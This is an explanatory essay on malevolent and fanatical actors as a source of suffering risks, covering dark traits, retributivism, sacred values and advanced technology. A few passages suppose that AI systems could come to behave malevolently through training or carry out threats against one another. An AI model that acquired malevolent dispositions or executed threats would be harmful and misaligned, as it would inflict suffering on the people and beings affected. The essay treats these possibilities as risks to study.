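# Malevolent actors and sadistic or punitive values as a source of suffering risk

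## What is meant by malevolent actors and suffering risks

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of an outcome containing vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. Human cruelty could cause such an outcome. Some people enjoy the suffering of others, and some believe that wrongdoers or enemies deserve to suffer without limit. Until now, even the dictators among them have depended on other people's obedience and eventually died. Since 2020, a few writers connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, have argued that advanced technology could remove both limits. They think that keeping cruel or fanatical people from controlling this technology is important and neglected.

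### Origin of the idea

Concern about s-risks came before the work on malevolent actors. The reading list in the EA Forum entry *S-risks* includes earlier essays by Brian Tomasik, by David Althaus with Lukas Gloor, and by Tobias Baumann. Althaus and Baumann (2020) then connected the subject to personality psychology in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They began with Hitler, Stalin and Mao, asked which traits the three seem to have shared, and proposed ways to keep people with those traits out of power. Their main proposal was tests that a clever liar could not fake. The EA Forum entry *Risks from malevolent actors* calls the essay pioneering.

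Two later essays extended it. *What is malevolence?* (2024) covers how malevolence is defined, how psychologists measure the traits, and how common they are. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), which Althaus wrote with Clare Harris and others, shifts the focus from personality to conviction, since people of ordinary character have also committed atrocities for causes they sincerely believed in.

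All three are long forum posts that acknowledge how much of their reasoning is conjecture. Althaus and Baumann say the evidence linking malevolent leaders to outcomes such as wars and failing institutions is fairly weak. *What is malevolence?* reports that almost no known published study examines dark traits with the long-term future in mind. Most of the relevant evidence therefore comes from psychologists, historians and political scientists who collected it for other reasons.

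### Deliberate suffering, by-products and nature

The definition of an s-risk in Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) requires suffering several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) greater than today's. Under this definition, modern animal farming does not qualify, and Althaus points out that wild animal suffering at its present extent does not either.

Baumann divides suffering into incidental, natural and agential, according to how it comes about. Suffering on a factory farm is incidental because it is a by-product. The owner wants cheap meat or eggs, and the cheapest way to produce them makes the animals miserable. A deer that starves in winter suffers naturally, with no agent causing it. A torturer who hurts a prisoner because he wants the prisoner to be in pain causes agential suffering, which is deliberate.

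The categories differ in the role that suffering plays in a person's aims, and this affects whether a compromise is possible. A farmer who could produce the same meat at the same price without misery would have no reason not to. Althaus argues that people who love wilderness value the ecosystem and not the pain in it, so they might accept a way of removing the pain while keeping the ecosystem. Someone who wants the pain itself can't be offered a similar compromise, because a painless substitute would lack what he wants.

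These categories are harder to separate than the examples suggest. If human settlers carried wildlife to other planets, Baumann would class the animals' suffering there as a by-product, although the same hunger and disease on Earth count as natural. He also classes violent entertainment as a by-product, imagining future simulations whose characters can feel. That seems right if the audience would enjoy fiction just as much, but if they want the victims' pain to be real, the suffering should count as deliberate. Threats are also hard to classify. Someone who threatens an atrocity to make an opponent yield would prefer never to carry it out, but if he does, he causes the suffering on purpose.

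Baumann offers all his scenarios as informed guesses. People tend to treat vivid examples as typical, and a tyrant with a torture chamber is an extremely vivid example. The s-risks described so far may be a small part of the total, and Baumann considers it an open question how the expected suffering divides among the categories.

### The dark tetrad

The essays describe malevolent actors using four traits from personality research, which psychologists group as the dark tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own advantage, together with indifference to morality and a view of other people as fit to exploit. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and entitlement, usually with a hunger for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with, in most measures, impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Sadism is the tendency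 to enjoy causing or watching others suffer. The first three traits make up the older and better-known dark triad. People who score high on one of the four traits tend to score high on the rest, and some researchers attribute this to a general "dark factor", much as others explain the correlations among mental tests by general intelligence.

Of the dark traits, only sadism includes a wish for others to suffer. The other traits are less directly relevant. Narcissists crave status, Machiavellians have few scruples about how they get it, and psychopaths are unmoved by what happens to others. *What is malevolence?* covers all these traits with one definition, a tendency "to disvalue (or to fail to value)" the well-being of others. A ruler who fails to value other people's well-being may let millions suffer as a by-product of his plans, while one who disvalues it may make them suffer on purpose.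 Dark traits can therefore contribute to s-risks even when nobody wants the suffering, for instance when a reckless leader of an AI project ignores warning signs. This is one reason the EA Forum entry treats malevolence as a factor that aggravates many risks rather than as a separate risk.

Psychopathy has a callous, manipulative side and an impulsive side. The two often occur in the same person, which is mildly reassuring because impulsive people tend to damage their own careers. Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who are callous but self-controlled. Such people have no reason to see a therapist and are seldom convicted of crimes, so the prisoners and patients whom clinicians study are a poor guide to them.

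All of these traits are continuous, like height or extraversion. Many people flatter their superiors and feel some pleasure when a political opponent stumbles, but very few would enjoy watching torture or kill a former friend to protect their own position. Calling someone a "psychopath" or "narcissist" requires a cut-off on this gradient, and clinicians in different countries sometimes put it in different places. Here, "malevolent actor" means a person with highly elevated dark traits and is not a diagnosis.

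*What is malevolence?* warns that someone who thinks of malevolence as all or nothing, rather than as a continuum, may see a colleague do something truly generous and wrongly conclude that he cannot have dark traits. The essay recommends thinking in probabilities, such as a 30% chance that a person has high levels of these traits, without passing a final verdict on his character. It also recommends compassion, arguing that nobody chooses such urges and that some people who have them dislike them. It considers this compassion compatible with firmly keeping the person away from power.

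### Enjoyment, desert and service to a cause

A trait describes how a person tends to behave, but it does not settle why he would want somebody to suffer. He may want this because he enjoys the suffering, thinks the victim deserves it, or believes that a cause requires it.

Sadists are motivated by enjoyment and need no justification, whereas retributivists are motivated by the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Retributivism holds that this suffering is good in itself, apart from any deterrent effect. A retributivist need not be cruel by temperament. A juror may hold that a murderer ought to suffer, take no pleasure in the thought, and want the punishment to stop at a definite point. Fanatical retributivism drops the usual limits on who deserves punishment, how severe it is and how long it lasts. *What is malevolence?* treats retributivism as a moral view that a person can reach by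 reasoning alone, and distinguishes it from vengefulness and spite. Vengefulness is the inclination to repay a perceived wrong with harm. Spite is the willingness to make oneself worse off in order to harm someone else, whether or not one thinks that person deserves it.

Ideological fanatics are motivated by service to a cause, and combine dogmatic certainty, hatred of an enemy group and acceptance of any means. Strong conviction alone is not fanaticism. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views but stayed open to evidence, built coalitions and opposed violence. Fanatics may inflict suffering only as a means to an end. During Stalin's Great Purge, the secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to invented treason, and an interrogator who believed in the Party could have done this work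 without enjoying it. Others in such a system have none of the three motives and conform out of fear or to advance their careers.

Each motive sometimes occurs without the other. The American serial killer Ted Bundy, another of the essay's examples, had no ideology to serve. Many fanatics are ready to die for their movement, which suggests that they are not self-centred.

Several motives seem to have been combined in the dictators who prompted this literature. After the failed attempt on his life in 1944, Hitler had plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, said that Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly. If so, the same act avenged him, gave him pleasure and protected a regime whose ideology called for destroying its enemies. But the evidence that he took pleasure in it is Speer's recollection, which Althaus and Baumann take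 from a 1976 biography. Conviction is easier to document. *What is malevolence?* notes that Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism long before it brought him any power. Hitler tried to put his dinner guests off meat with graphic descriptions of slaughterhouses. People with high levels of dark traits can evidently also hold sincere beliefs, and even a kind of sincere moral concern.

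A person who likes to hurt others has reason to adopt an ideology that says his victims deserve it. The ideology can also bring him millions of followers who are not cruel themselves. Althaus suspects that the moral motive may be more worrying than the sadistic one. A sadist enjoys inflicting pain, but a fanatic may think it good to inflict pain on every wrongdoer, and he may count everyone who rejects his ideology as a wrongdoer.

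### Five claims to test

The case for treating malevolent or fanatical people as a source of s-risk depends on five claims, and a different kind of evidence is relevant to each.

1. People with highly elevated dark traits, or with fanatical or extremely punitive values, exist in sufficient numbers. The evidence consists of personality tests, laboratory experiments and opinion surveys.
2. Some of them gain great power. Studies of dark traits among politicians, executives and other leaders bear on this.
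3. Their character changes what happens once they have power. Here the evidence is the historical record of leaders, ideologies and atrocities.
4. Advanced AI removes the limits on what they can do. Nobody has yet observed this, so the support comes from reasoning about scenarios and from experiments on existing AI models.
5. Others can detect them beforehand. The accuracy of tests and the record of existing vetting systems bear on this.

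Advanced AI means AI able to do most of the work, including military and administrative work, that now needs many people. This matters because tyrants have always depended on soldiers, guards and clerks, who can refuse orders, desert or rebel, while machines that replaced them might not. Much AI safety research aims at intent-aligned AI, meaning systems that do what their operators intend, but such systems offer no protection against a cruel operator. Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with such a system and the technology to live indefinitely. The result could be lock-in, where one ruler or one set of values becomes permanent or nearly so.

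Because the claims build on one another, doubts about them compound. Someone who is 80% confident of each of the first four, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% confident of all four together (0.8⁴). How much a modest probability matters also depends on the size of the possible harm, which could be enormous. The claims also interact. If the route to power favours ruthlessness strongly enough, as it may in North Korea, malevolent people could end up in charge even if they are very rare in the population. *What is malevolence?* cautions that its prevalence figures come mostly from Western democracies.

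The claim about character is the hardest to test fairly. Althaus and Baumann concede that historians and journalists may look for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. Political instability or extremist ideology might also explain the atrocities better than anyone's personality. In reply, Althaus and Baumann point to leaders such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, who rose within autocratic systems but governed comparatively well. These examples make the claim plausible, but they are hand-picked and cannot show how much of the difference was due to character.

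The danger could be real even if nobody could identify the dangerous people. Screening would then be useless, and protection would have to come from arrangements that deny anyone the power to do such harm. Detection is also harder for some motives than others. Hitler published his hatreds and advocated violence in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, years before he took office, so his fanaticism was public. A self-controlled sadist with no ideology has strong reasons to hide his sadism, and no existing test of dark traits reliably detects them in a capable person who is trying to hide them.

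## The argument that malevolent individuals are a neglected source of risk

Researchers who study global catastrophes have written much more about dangerous technologies than about the people who might use them. *Who would destroy the world?*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2016, illustrates this gap with two imaginary worlds. In one, almost every citizen has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world. In the other, only one such weapon exists. The first world might still be safer if nobody there wanted to use the weapons and somebody in the second world did. Althaus and Baumann made a similar point about rulers in 2020.

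### The 2020 argument

Althaus and Baumann argue that people with highly elevated dark traits have often gained power, and their essay lists Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Mussolini, Saddam Hussein, Ceaușescu and Pol Pot as examples. Millions died under several of these men, and the essay argues that the rulers' character contributed to the deaths, alongside political instability and ideology. As evidence, it notes that Khrushchev and Gorbachev did much less harm than Stalin, though all three were Marxist-Leninists. Althaus and Baumann also infer that such traits probably have some influence on large atrocities because psychopathy strongly predicts homicide, including planned homicide. The analogy is loose, because a dictator, unlike a murderer, acts through thousands of other people.

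The argument must also connect these rulers with the distant future. The essay suggests that without Stalin and Mao, a communist China would have been less likely, and there might now be less danger of war or of an arms race over AI. It acknowledges that one could also argue the opposite, that the Second World War made the world more stable by leading to the United Nations. Nobody can check either account, so the argument depends mostly on its last step, that advanced technology could make a cruel ruler's power far greater and more lasting than Stalin's. If so, keeping such people out of power would be valuable on almost any moral view.

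A commenter on the 2020 essay thought it overstated the importance of a ruler's character. In *The Dictator's Handbook*, the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that a dictator survives by rewarding the small group whose support he needs, at everyone else's expense, which gives any dictator similar reasons to behave badly. The commenter added that torture is more common in autocracies with several parties than in one-party states. This pattern is easier to explain if regimes use torture to police the line between permitted and forbidden dissent than if torture expresses the ruler's cruelty. A researcher collaborating with Althaus looked up the figures and found that they covered only 1985 to 1996, and that the gap was about 30% of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the variation among countries. The commenter accepted that this left plenty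 of room for personality to matter.

### Four routes to harm

Direct cruelty is the simplest route. A sadist with total control could make people suffer because he enjoys it, and nobody would be left to restrain him.

Malevolent leaders may also increase risk through recklessness. People who score high on psychopathy tend to take more extreme risks, and Althaus and Baumann worry about how such a person would handle something like the Cuban Missile Crisis. A commenter objected that Hitler was rather cautious about the risk of a nuclear weapon igniting the atmosphere, and that Stalin avoided a third world war. One of the authors, also arguing from individual cases, replied that a less malevolent German leader would probably have been more cautious than Hitler, who might well have used nuclear weapons in 1945 if he had had them.

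Malevolent people may also be more willing to make threats and carry them out. In an example with invented figures, a ruler demands something worth 10 points to him and threatens an atrocity if refused. His opponent gives way 60% of the time, and otherwise the ruler carries out the threat. If committing the atrocity would horrify him and lose him 30 points, the threat is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so he does better not to make it. If he cares nothing for the victims and loses only 2 points in expense, the threat is worth 5.2. For a sadist who gains 3 points overall from committing the atrocity, it is worth 7.2. The sadist would still prefer surrender, but both he and the indifferent ruler would commit the atrocity 40% of the time.

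A reputation for callousness makes peace harder to negotiate. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that people tend to believe a fanatic's threats more readily than his promises, and the same should hold for anyone known to be ruthless. Peace settlements depend on promises, so two sides can fight even when both would gain from a deal. Such distrust can be reasonable. Hitler, for example, invaded the Soviet Union less than two years after signing a non-aggression pact with it.

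There is little direct evidence on threats. Althaus and Baumann cite Jonason, Slomski and Partyka (2012), who found that employees with higher dark triad traits were more likely to use hard tactics at work, including threats of punishment. They also cite Gallagher and Allen (2014), who found that US presidents scoring higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. The second finding is more relevant, but its sample is small because there have been fewer than fifty presidents.

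The last route is through damage to institutions. A corrupt ruler who censors the press and ignores the courts leaves a country less able to resist the next such ruler or to manage a crisis sensibly. The essay also cites Bowler and Karp (2004), who found that political scandals lower trust in government. Its claim that malevolent politicians cause more scandals is a guess, though a plausible one.

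Most of these routes end in disasters that already have names, such as nuclear war, totalitarianism or an accident with AI. Althaus and Baumann therefore treat malevolence as something that worsens broad risk factors rather than as a separate catastrophe. Listing it separately would count the same wars twice. It resembles smoking, which raises the risk of several diseases without being one itself. Direct cruelty fits this description less well, because malevolence then causes the suffering without an intermediate disaster.

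### How growing control changes the sources of harm

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also argues that, as technology advances, deliberate harm will make up a larger share of the harm that remains. Most deaths today result from disease, ageing, hunger and accidents, which nobody intends. As people gain control over nature, they can prevent more of these deaths, and those from infectious disease and starvation have already fallen dramatically since 1800. In a civilisation with nearly every possible technology, little would happen that its most powerful members had not chosen or at least allowed. The essay compares this focus on intent with the law, which treats murder as worse than manslaughter partly because a murderer's intention better predicts what he will do next.

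The argument's weak point is the phrase "or at least allowed". Child mortality fell because parents, doctors and governments wanted it to fall. Over the same period, people gained much more control over the lives of farm animals and used it to produce cheaper meat in ways that caused more suffering. A critic raised this example in the discussion under Althaus's *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an earlier and shorter post. Greater control reduces accidental harm only if someone with that control cares about the harm. The argument does establish that more of what happens will depend on the values of the powerful, but those values include indifference as well as cruelty.

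### Expected harm as a product

It helps to write the direct route to mass suffering as a multiplication:

Expected harm = (chance that one person or small group gains unchecked control) × (chance that the holder is malevolent) × (chance that a malevolent holder inflicts mass suffering) × (scale of the suffering)

Each chance is the chance that a condition holds if the earlier ones do. If the three chances are 5%, 5% and 20%, the product is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The table compares that middle case with a sceptic's estimates and a worried person's. All the figures are invented, and 1 on the scale represents all the suffering on Earth so far.

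| Factor | Sceptic | Middle | Worried | Worried ÷ sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked control | 0.5% | 5% | 20% | 40 |
| Holder is malevolent | 1% | 5% | 50% | 50 |
| Holder inflicts mass suffering | 5% | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| All three | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 | 20,000 |
| Scale | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected harm | 0.000025 | 0.5 | 50,000 | 2 billion |

On these figures, the two people disagree more about scale than about the three probabilities combined. Scale depends on how long such a regime could last and on whether computer programs could suffer, since programs could be copied in enormous numbers. The last line of the table will not persuade someone who distrusts any argument that multiplies a small guessed probability by an enormous guessed stake. Scale matters less when comparing this risk with another danger from the same technology, such as suffering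 as a by-product of an enormous future economy. That danger could be just as large, so which of the two deserves more attention depends on their probabilities.

The chance that the holder of power is malevolent has the widest range of these probabilities, because it depends on how strongly the route to power favours malevolent people. If 1% of the population is malevolent, and malevolent people are five times as likely as others to end up in control, the chance that the holder is malevolent is 5 ÷ (5 + 99), or about 5%. If they are 99 times as likely, it is 50%. One commenter on the 2020 essay suggested that a ratio of 99 to 1 was imaginable during a revolution. Another considered the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao, along with Pinochet, Mussolini and Bashar al-Assad, and thought 5 to 1 more realistic.

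In another exchange there, a commenter described how a violent system could select strongly for rulers who will kill. A country's first dictator may refuse to kill rival generals and die for it. By the third or fourth, the commenter argued, the survivor is either willing to kill or has decided that he would rather kill than be killed. By the commenter's count, Saddam Hussein was the fifth Iraqi leader in 21 years to take power by coup. Such a system makes malevolent rulers more likely, but people of fairly ordinary character may act the same way once in power.

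The third probability is well below 100%, because sadism is the only dark trait that includes a wish for others to suffer, and some people with cruel urges would get rid of them if they could. But Althaus quotes Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who sees no reason to assume that a head of state with very bad values would become nice once rich or powerful.

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. Under this formula, measures that make unchecked control less likely therefore do as much good as measures that keep malevolent people away from it. They also protect against undetected malevolent people and against rulers who do terrible harm without being malevolent. The formula leaves out recklessness, threats and damaged institutions, which can cause harm even when the ruler's power is far from total.

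### How neglected the work is

A small, closely connected group of people has worked on malevolence with the long-term future in mind. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with s-risks, funded Althaus's work on the 2020 essay. Althaus and Baumann also helped write *Reducing Risks from Malevolent Actors*, an Effective Thesis profile for students choosing a research topic, which in 2022 directed interested readers to the Center. Most of the profile's reading list is ordinary academic work on personality, genetics and politics.

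80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, rates the problem "sometimes recommended" and knows of very little work on it. It says this work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer good opportunities than in its top priority areas. The problem seems to have been outside those priorities from the start, since a forum post called *Problem areas beyond 80,000 Hours' current priorities* linked to the essay two months after it appeared.

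Althaus and Baumann attribute the lack of interest in better tests of malevolence partly to people overlooking the problem and partly to how little they can do about it. Most people think they can already spot a bad character. Such tests would also be difficult and expensive to develop, and a ruthless leader may be useful to his own company or party. In the comments, one of the authors described this last reason as a social dilemma, because a movement that excludes such leaders may lose to one that welcomes them. Another commenter doubted that such leaders are useful at all, and suggested that they mainly push out more capable colleagues. If so, any single group could benefit from excluding them without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

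Political scientists and democracy campaigners might object that they already work on this subject and that it has never been neglected, and Althaus and Baumann largely agree. They say that much of political philosophy is about keeping power out of the wrong hands, and that tens of millions of people already oppose dangerous ideologies or work for stability and the rule of law. They claim only that the narrower work on personality is neglected. Even there, a commenter pointed them to political selection, an existing field in economics that studies how different institutions bring different kinds of people to power.

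A commenter who works on government institutions in Britain made the opposite complaint, that the essay had been too quick to dismiss political work as crowded. The commenter compared this to calling AI safety crowded because many companies are building AI. In the commenter's view, few of the groups that promote democracy concentrate on rules that would stop a malevolent leader in particular, such as having people vote for parties rather than individual leaders. Conservative members of parliament could remove Boris Johnson whenever they chose, the commenter wrote, while Republicans had no such power over Donald Trump. The authors replied that they had said little about politics mainly because they knew little about it.

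The authors have since come to favour measures that more people already work on. In the comments, one of them called structural reforms more promising overall and defended the work on personality as a neglected alternative for people whose skills suit it. The same author later commented that they were more pessimistic about technological solutions and more hopeful about investigative journalism and support for whistleblowers. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* recommends preventing AI-enabled coups and protecting AI systems from theft, and says that most of its proposals are not new. The case that the area is neglected is therefore strong for research on detecting dangerous people and weak for most of the measures these writers now favour.

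### Indifference, incompetence and conflict between AI systems

Malevolence could be neglected and still be a minor cause of suffering. Althaus and Baumann write that many of the world's biggest problems come mostly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures to coordinate, and they argue only that malevolence causes enough harm to deserve some work. The argument about growing control supports giving malevolence more weight relative to incompetence, since better technology should prevent many blunders. But a single blunder with a powerful technology could also do more damage than before.

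Conflict between AI systems is harder to set aside. Althaus and Baumann accept that AI systems could come to behave malevolently without any malevolent human involved, if such behaviour proved useful during training. They add that AI systems might inherit a readiness to threaten from the people who build or control them. A developer who thinks the first path is more likely has more reason to work on how the systems are trained than on the character of whoever is in charge. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says that deliberately inflicted suffering plausibly makes up most of the suffering expected in future. But this includes suffering that AI systems inflict when carrying out threats against one another, so it does not show that human cruelty is the main source.

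The fullest discussion of indifference is under Althaus's earlier post. Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, had argued that people will use future technology mainly to satisfy selfish desires. Althaus found this plausible but not very worrying, because most people care a little about animals and other strangers, and technology should make it easier to be kind. The critic answered that it could also make cruelty more profitable. For example, the most effective way to train AI systems might hurt them. Althaus agreed that this was possible but thought that altruists could pay selfish developers to use a slightly less efficient method. They could not easily make such a bargain with someone who wanted the suffering. Suffering from indifference is therefore easier to prevent, but it could still be the larger problem if nobody offers to pay. Althaus said that he probably worries about it more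 than most people who work on s-risks.

A similar point applies to rulers who only want to conquer. A comment in the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that they have no motive to make anyone suffer without end and would be open to compromise. The essay says that selfish desires tend to be easier to satisfy than moral ones, and enjoyment of cruelty is a selfish desire. Even a sadist might therefore be content with a number of victims that is horrifying but far too small for an s-risk, whereas someone who believes that every wrongdoer ought to suffer would not be content with a limited number.

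## How punitive and fanatical values could lead to deliberate mass suffering

Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, but very few of them want anything like an s-risk. Philosophers have defended a strictly limited version of this belief for centuries. The danger comes from people who discard those limits, and theories of fanaticism are attempts to explain why someone would do so.

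### Retributivism and its limits

Most retributivists hold that nobody may punish the innocent, and that punishment must be proportionate to the harm and to how much the offender is to blame for it. Immanuel Kant, the best-known retributivist, thought that murderers must die, but that their executioners must not abuse them and that punishments such as quartering dishonour humanity itself.

Retributivists believe that what an offender deserves both justifies punishment and limits it. If a thief deserves one year in prison, whoever imposes a second year wrongs him. Moderate retributivists argue that this makes their view safer than its main rival, which justifies punishment by its good effects. Someone who cares only about deterrence has no objection in principle to torturing a pickpocket, or framing an innocent man, if this would prevent enough crime. Moderates also say that guilt belongs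 to the person who did the act, so it cannot pass to his relatives or to everyone who shares his religion. They think no one can deserve endless suffering, since a human being can do only finite harm in a finite life.

A rough formula shows how much depends on these limits:

Total punishment = number of offenders × severity × duration

If all eight billion people alive deserved, on average, one day of severe suffering for the worst things they had done, the total would be about 22 million years. That is appalling but finite, so the suffering of a single person punished forever would eventually exceed it.

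Treating beliefs or family ties as crimes increases the number of offenders. In a 1937 toast, Stalin promised to destroy anyone who threatened the state's unity "by his deeds or his thoughts", along with their kin. If guilt can be infinite, there is no limit to how severe or long a punishment can be. The Christian theologians Thomas Aquinas and Jonathan Edwards both argued that a sin against an infinite God carries infinite guilt, so eternal punishment is proportionate. A revolutionary could reason similarly about enemies who prevent humanity from reaching a perfect society. Punishment can also continue indefinitely through neglect, if nobody sets an end date or reviews the sentence, though until now even the cruellest executions have ended with the victim's death.

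A moderate retributivist can fairly reply that these are mistakes about who is guilty and how guilty they are, but this defence of the theory offers little protection against people who make the mistakes. Proportionality is also better at ranking punishments than at setting their level. A code that punished theft with a year of torture and murder with a century of it would still rank murder above theft. Ruling out the torture requires another principle, such as respect for the offender as a person. Althaus and his co-authors reject retributivism altogether because they think nobody has the kind of free will that could make suffering deserved, but they expect moderate retributivists to share their fear of the fanatical version.

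People who reject retributive punishment in theory can still feel the desire for it. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who denies free will, opens his 2017 book *Behave* with a fantasy of keeping Hitler alive, paralysed and in agony, so that every moment feels endless. Sapolsky insists that he would never act on it. The fantasy has no limit on severity or duration, but it concerns one man. An s-risk would require someone to feel this way about millions of people and act on it.

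### What makes a belief fanatical

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies three components of fanaticism, which it calls the "fanatical triad". The first is dogmatic certainty. A fanatic considers one authority infallible, such as a holy book, a leader or a party, and regards doubt as wicked as well as mistaken. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, had a slogan that its organisation could not make mistakes.

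The second component is dividing the world into good and evil. The fanatic devotes himself entirely to his own side and blames the other for almost everything. He may come to see people who disagree with him about details as enemies too. Stalin executed the communist followers of Trotsky, and the jihadist group ISIS killed Muslims it considered insufficiently pious. The third component is unconstrained violence. With so much at stake, the fanatic regards mercy and honesty as weaknesses. In 1918 a Bolshevik newspaper promised to make "our hearts cruel, hard, and immovable".

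The essay argues that the most dangerous fanatics have high levels of certainty, hatred of a group, and willingness to use any means. A Nazi who treated his racial theory as a hypothesis might change his mind, and one who refused to use violence would do much less harm. Each trait also weakens a limit on punishment. Hatred of a group increases the number of people seen as offenders, and willingness to use any means allows punishment of any severity. Certainty removes the doubt that might lead someone to reopen a case, so a punishment can continue indefinitely.

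The triad doesn't fully explain why a fanatic's conviction should turn into violence. The philosopher Paul Katsafanas offers an explanation in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (2019). He starts with John Locke, David Hume and Kant, who saw fanaticism mainly as a failure of reason. On their account, a fanatic is devoted to an ideal, refuses to question it and claims that it comes from a source beyond reason, such as a revelation. Katsafanas objects that a tolerant pope or a Buddhist sage could fit this description. He calls such people true believers.

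In his account, a true believer becomes a fanatic when he meets four further conditions: he treats some value as sacred, needs it to hold his identity together, thinks the value itself is harmed when others do not accept it, and identifies with a group that shares it.

The condition about other people's acceptance explains much of why fanatics become hostile to dissenters. An environmentalist may want others to share her values because she cannot save the forests alone. By contrast, someone who opposes same-sex marriage because he thinks it makes traditional marriage less sacred can still live by his own value, but other people's refusal to honour it seems to damage it. If his identity also depends on the value, he experiences disagreement as an attack on himself and begins to see dissenters as enemies to suppress. Katsafanas claims only that this disposes people to violence, since circumstances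 or other commitments may hold them back. He contrasts such people with the Amish, who keep their sacred values without worrying whether the rest of society shares them.

If this account is right, a fanatic may not be satisfied even after he has won, because a few remaining doubters would still threaten him. He also would not be content to let dissenters live undisturbed, even far away.

In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, Katsafanas also describes how fanaticism spreads. A movement tells people who feel humiliated that outsiders are to blame for all their troubles. This gives them a group to belong to and someone to attack. It also makes their injury central to their identity, so giving up the hatred would mean losing much of their sense of who they are.

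Social psychologists study a related state, identity fusion, in which a group or cause becomes so much a part of someone that defending it feels like self-defence. Fusion does not require a moral belief, a fragile personality or an enemy. In six studies, psychologists asked Americans and Spaniards about gun rights or abortion and measured their fusion, sacred values and moral conviction. All three were related to people's stated willingness to fight and die for their side, but fusion was the strongest predictor when the psychologists compared all three. In the Spanish study, feedback that contradicted people's views of themselves strengthened the link between fusion and this willingness, which fits Katsafanas's emphasis on a threatened self. But participants were only answering questionnaires about sacrificing themselves, and a person may be willing to die for a cause without wishing to torture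 anyone for it.

### Why sacred values block compromise

Katsafanas defines a sacred value by three conditions. Its holder must not give it up for any amount of an ordinary value, must not even contemplate most such trades, and would not abandon it because of any argument, though they may be happy to argue. Such values are common. Most parents, for example, would refuse to name a price for their child. Katsafanas thinks that valuable parts of ethical life depend on sacred values.

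In a dispute, however, a sacred value can eliminate every deal that both sides would prefer to war. Suppose two states claim a territory worth 1 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side, so both would do better with any division that gives each between 0.4 and 0.6.

Now suppose that one state holds the whole territory sacred and places no value on having only part of it. It would rather fight, which is worth 0.4, than accept half, which is worth 0. The other state would rather fight than hand over everything, so no acceptable deal remains, even though only one side's values have changed. The political scientist James Fearon calls this an issue indivisibility, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives sovereignty over Jerusalem as an example.

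A sacred value can also make hopeless wars look worthwhile. Suppose a group values victory at 1 and the losses from fighting at 0.1. A 1% chance of victory is then worth only 0.01, too little to justify fighting. If the group valued victory at 1,000, the same chance would be worth 10, a hundred times the losses. ISIS had a budget of perhaps $2 billion when it fought a coalition backed by the United States, which spent hundreds of billions on its military.

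Ordinarily, one side could offer the other money in return for a concession. The essay cites Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007), who tested such offers on Israelis and Palestinians. Among people who held the disputed issues sacred, material incentives increased violent opposition to a compromise. Violent opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values. Sacred values therefore do not rule out every agreement, but offering money for one can backfire. Leaders who compromise may also face danger from their own side. Religious extremists killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981 and Israel's prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 after each had made peace agreements.

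The same difficulty could arise in negotiations about the long-term future. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society with plenty of both. But no such design would suit someone who wants heretics to suffer, and if he holds their punishment sacred, he may consider it a betrayal to accept payment for giving it up. Much depends on which values people hold sacred. Someone who holds human rights sacred mainly asks others not to kill or torture, which leaves room for most other aims, and no bribe will persuade him to permit torture.

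### Routes to created hells

The most extreme outcome described in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is a created hell, a physical or simulated place where people are punished with endless suffering. The essay presents its accounts of how this could happen as speculation.

Believers might build a hell to make scripture come true. ISIS fought for Dabiq, a Syrian town of little strategic importance, because a saying attributed to Muhammad places an apocalyptic battle there. A ruler with sufficiently advanced technology might likewise try to build both a heaven and a hell as an act of faith. He could cite the Quran, which says that those in hell will receive new skin when theirs has burned, so that they keep feeling the punishment, or Aquinas, who wrote that the blessed will see the sufferings of the damned and rejoice in their punishment. But Dabiq is a weak precedent for creating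 a hell, because the prophecy about the battle gives human fighters a part to play, whereas scripture leaves the punishment of the damned to God.

The theological reply is that God alone made hell and final judgement belongs to him, as Christianity and Islam both teach, so a human being who builds one usurps God's place. Althaus and his co-authors accept this. They know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and they expect most believers to find the idea blasphemous. A believer who trusts God to punish the wicked also has no need to do it himself. The danger may therefore come from someone who needs visible proof to sustain their faith, much like Katsafanas's fanatic, whose values are fragile. A sadist looking for an excuse could also misuse passages about hell.

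Many religious people reject eternal torment. Christian universalists believe that God will eventually save everyone, and annihilationists believe that the unsaved cease to exist. Sufism, a mystical tradition within Islam, emphasises divine mercy over retribution. Hinduism and Buddhism also have hells, but people stay there only until their bad karma runs out, and their suffering is a natural consequence of their actions rather than a punishment anyone ought to want. These teachings make eternal torment less likely to win wide support, but they would not restrain a ruler who rejects them and doesn't need anyone's agreement.

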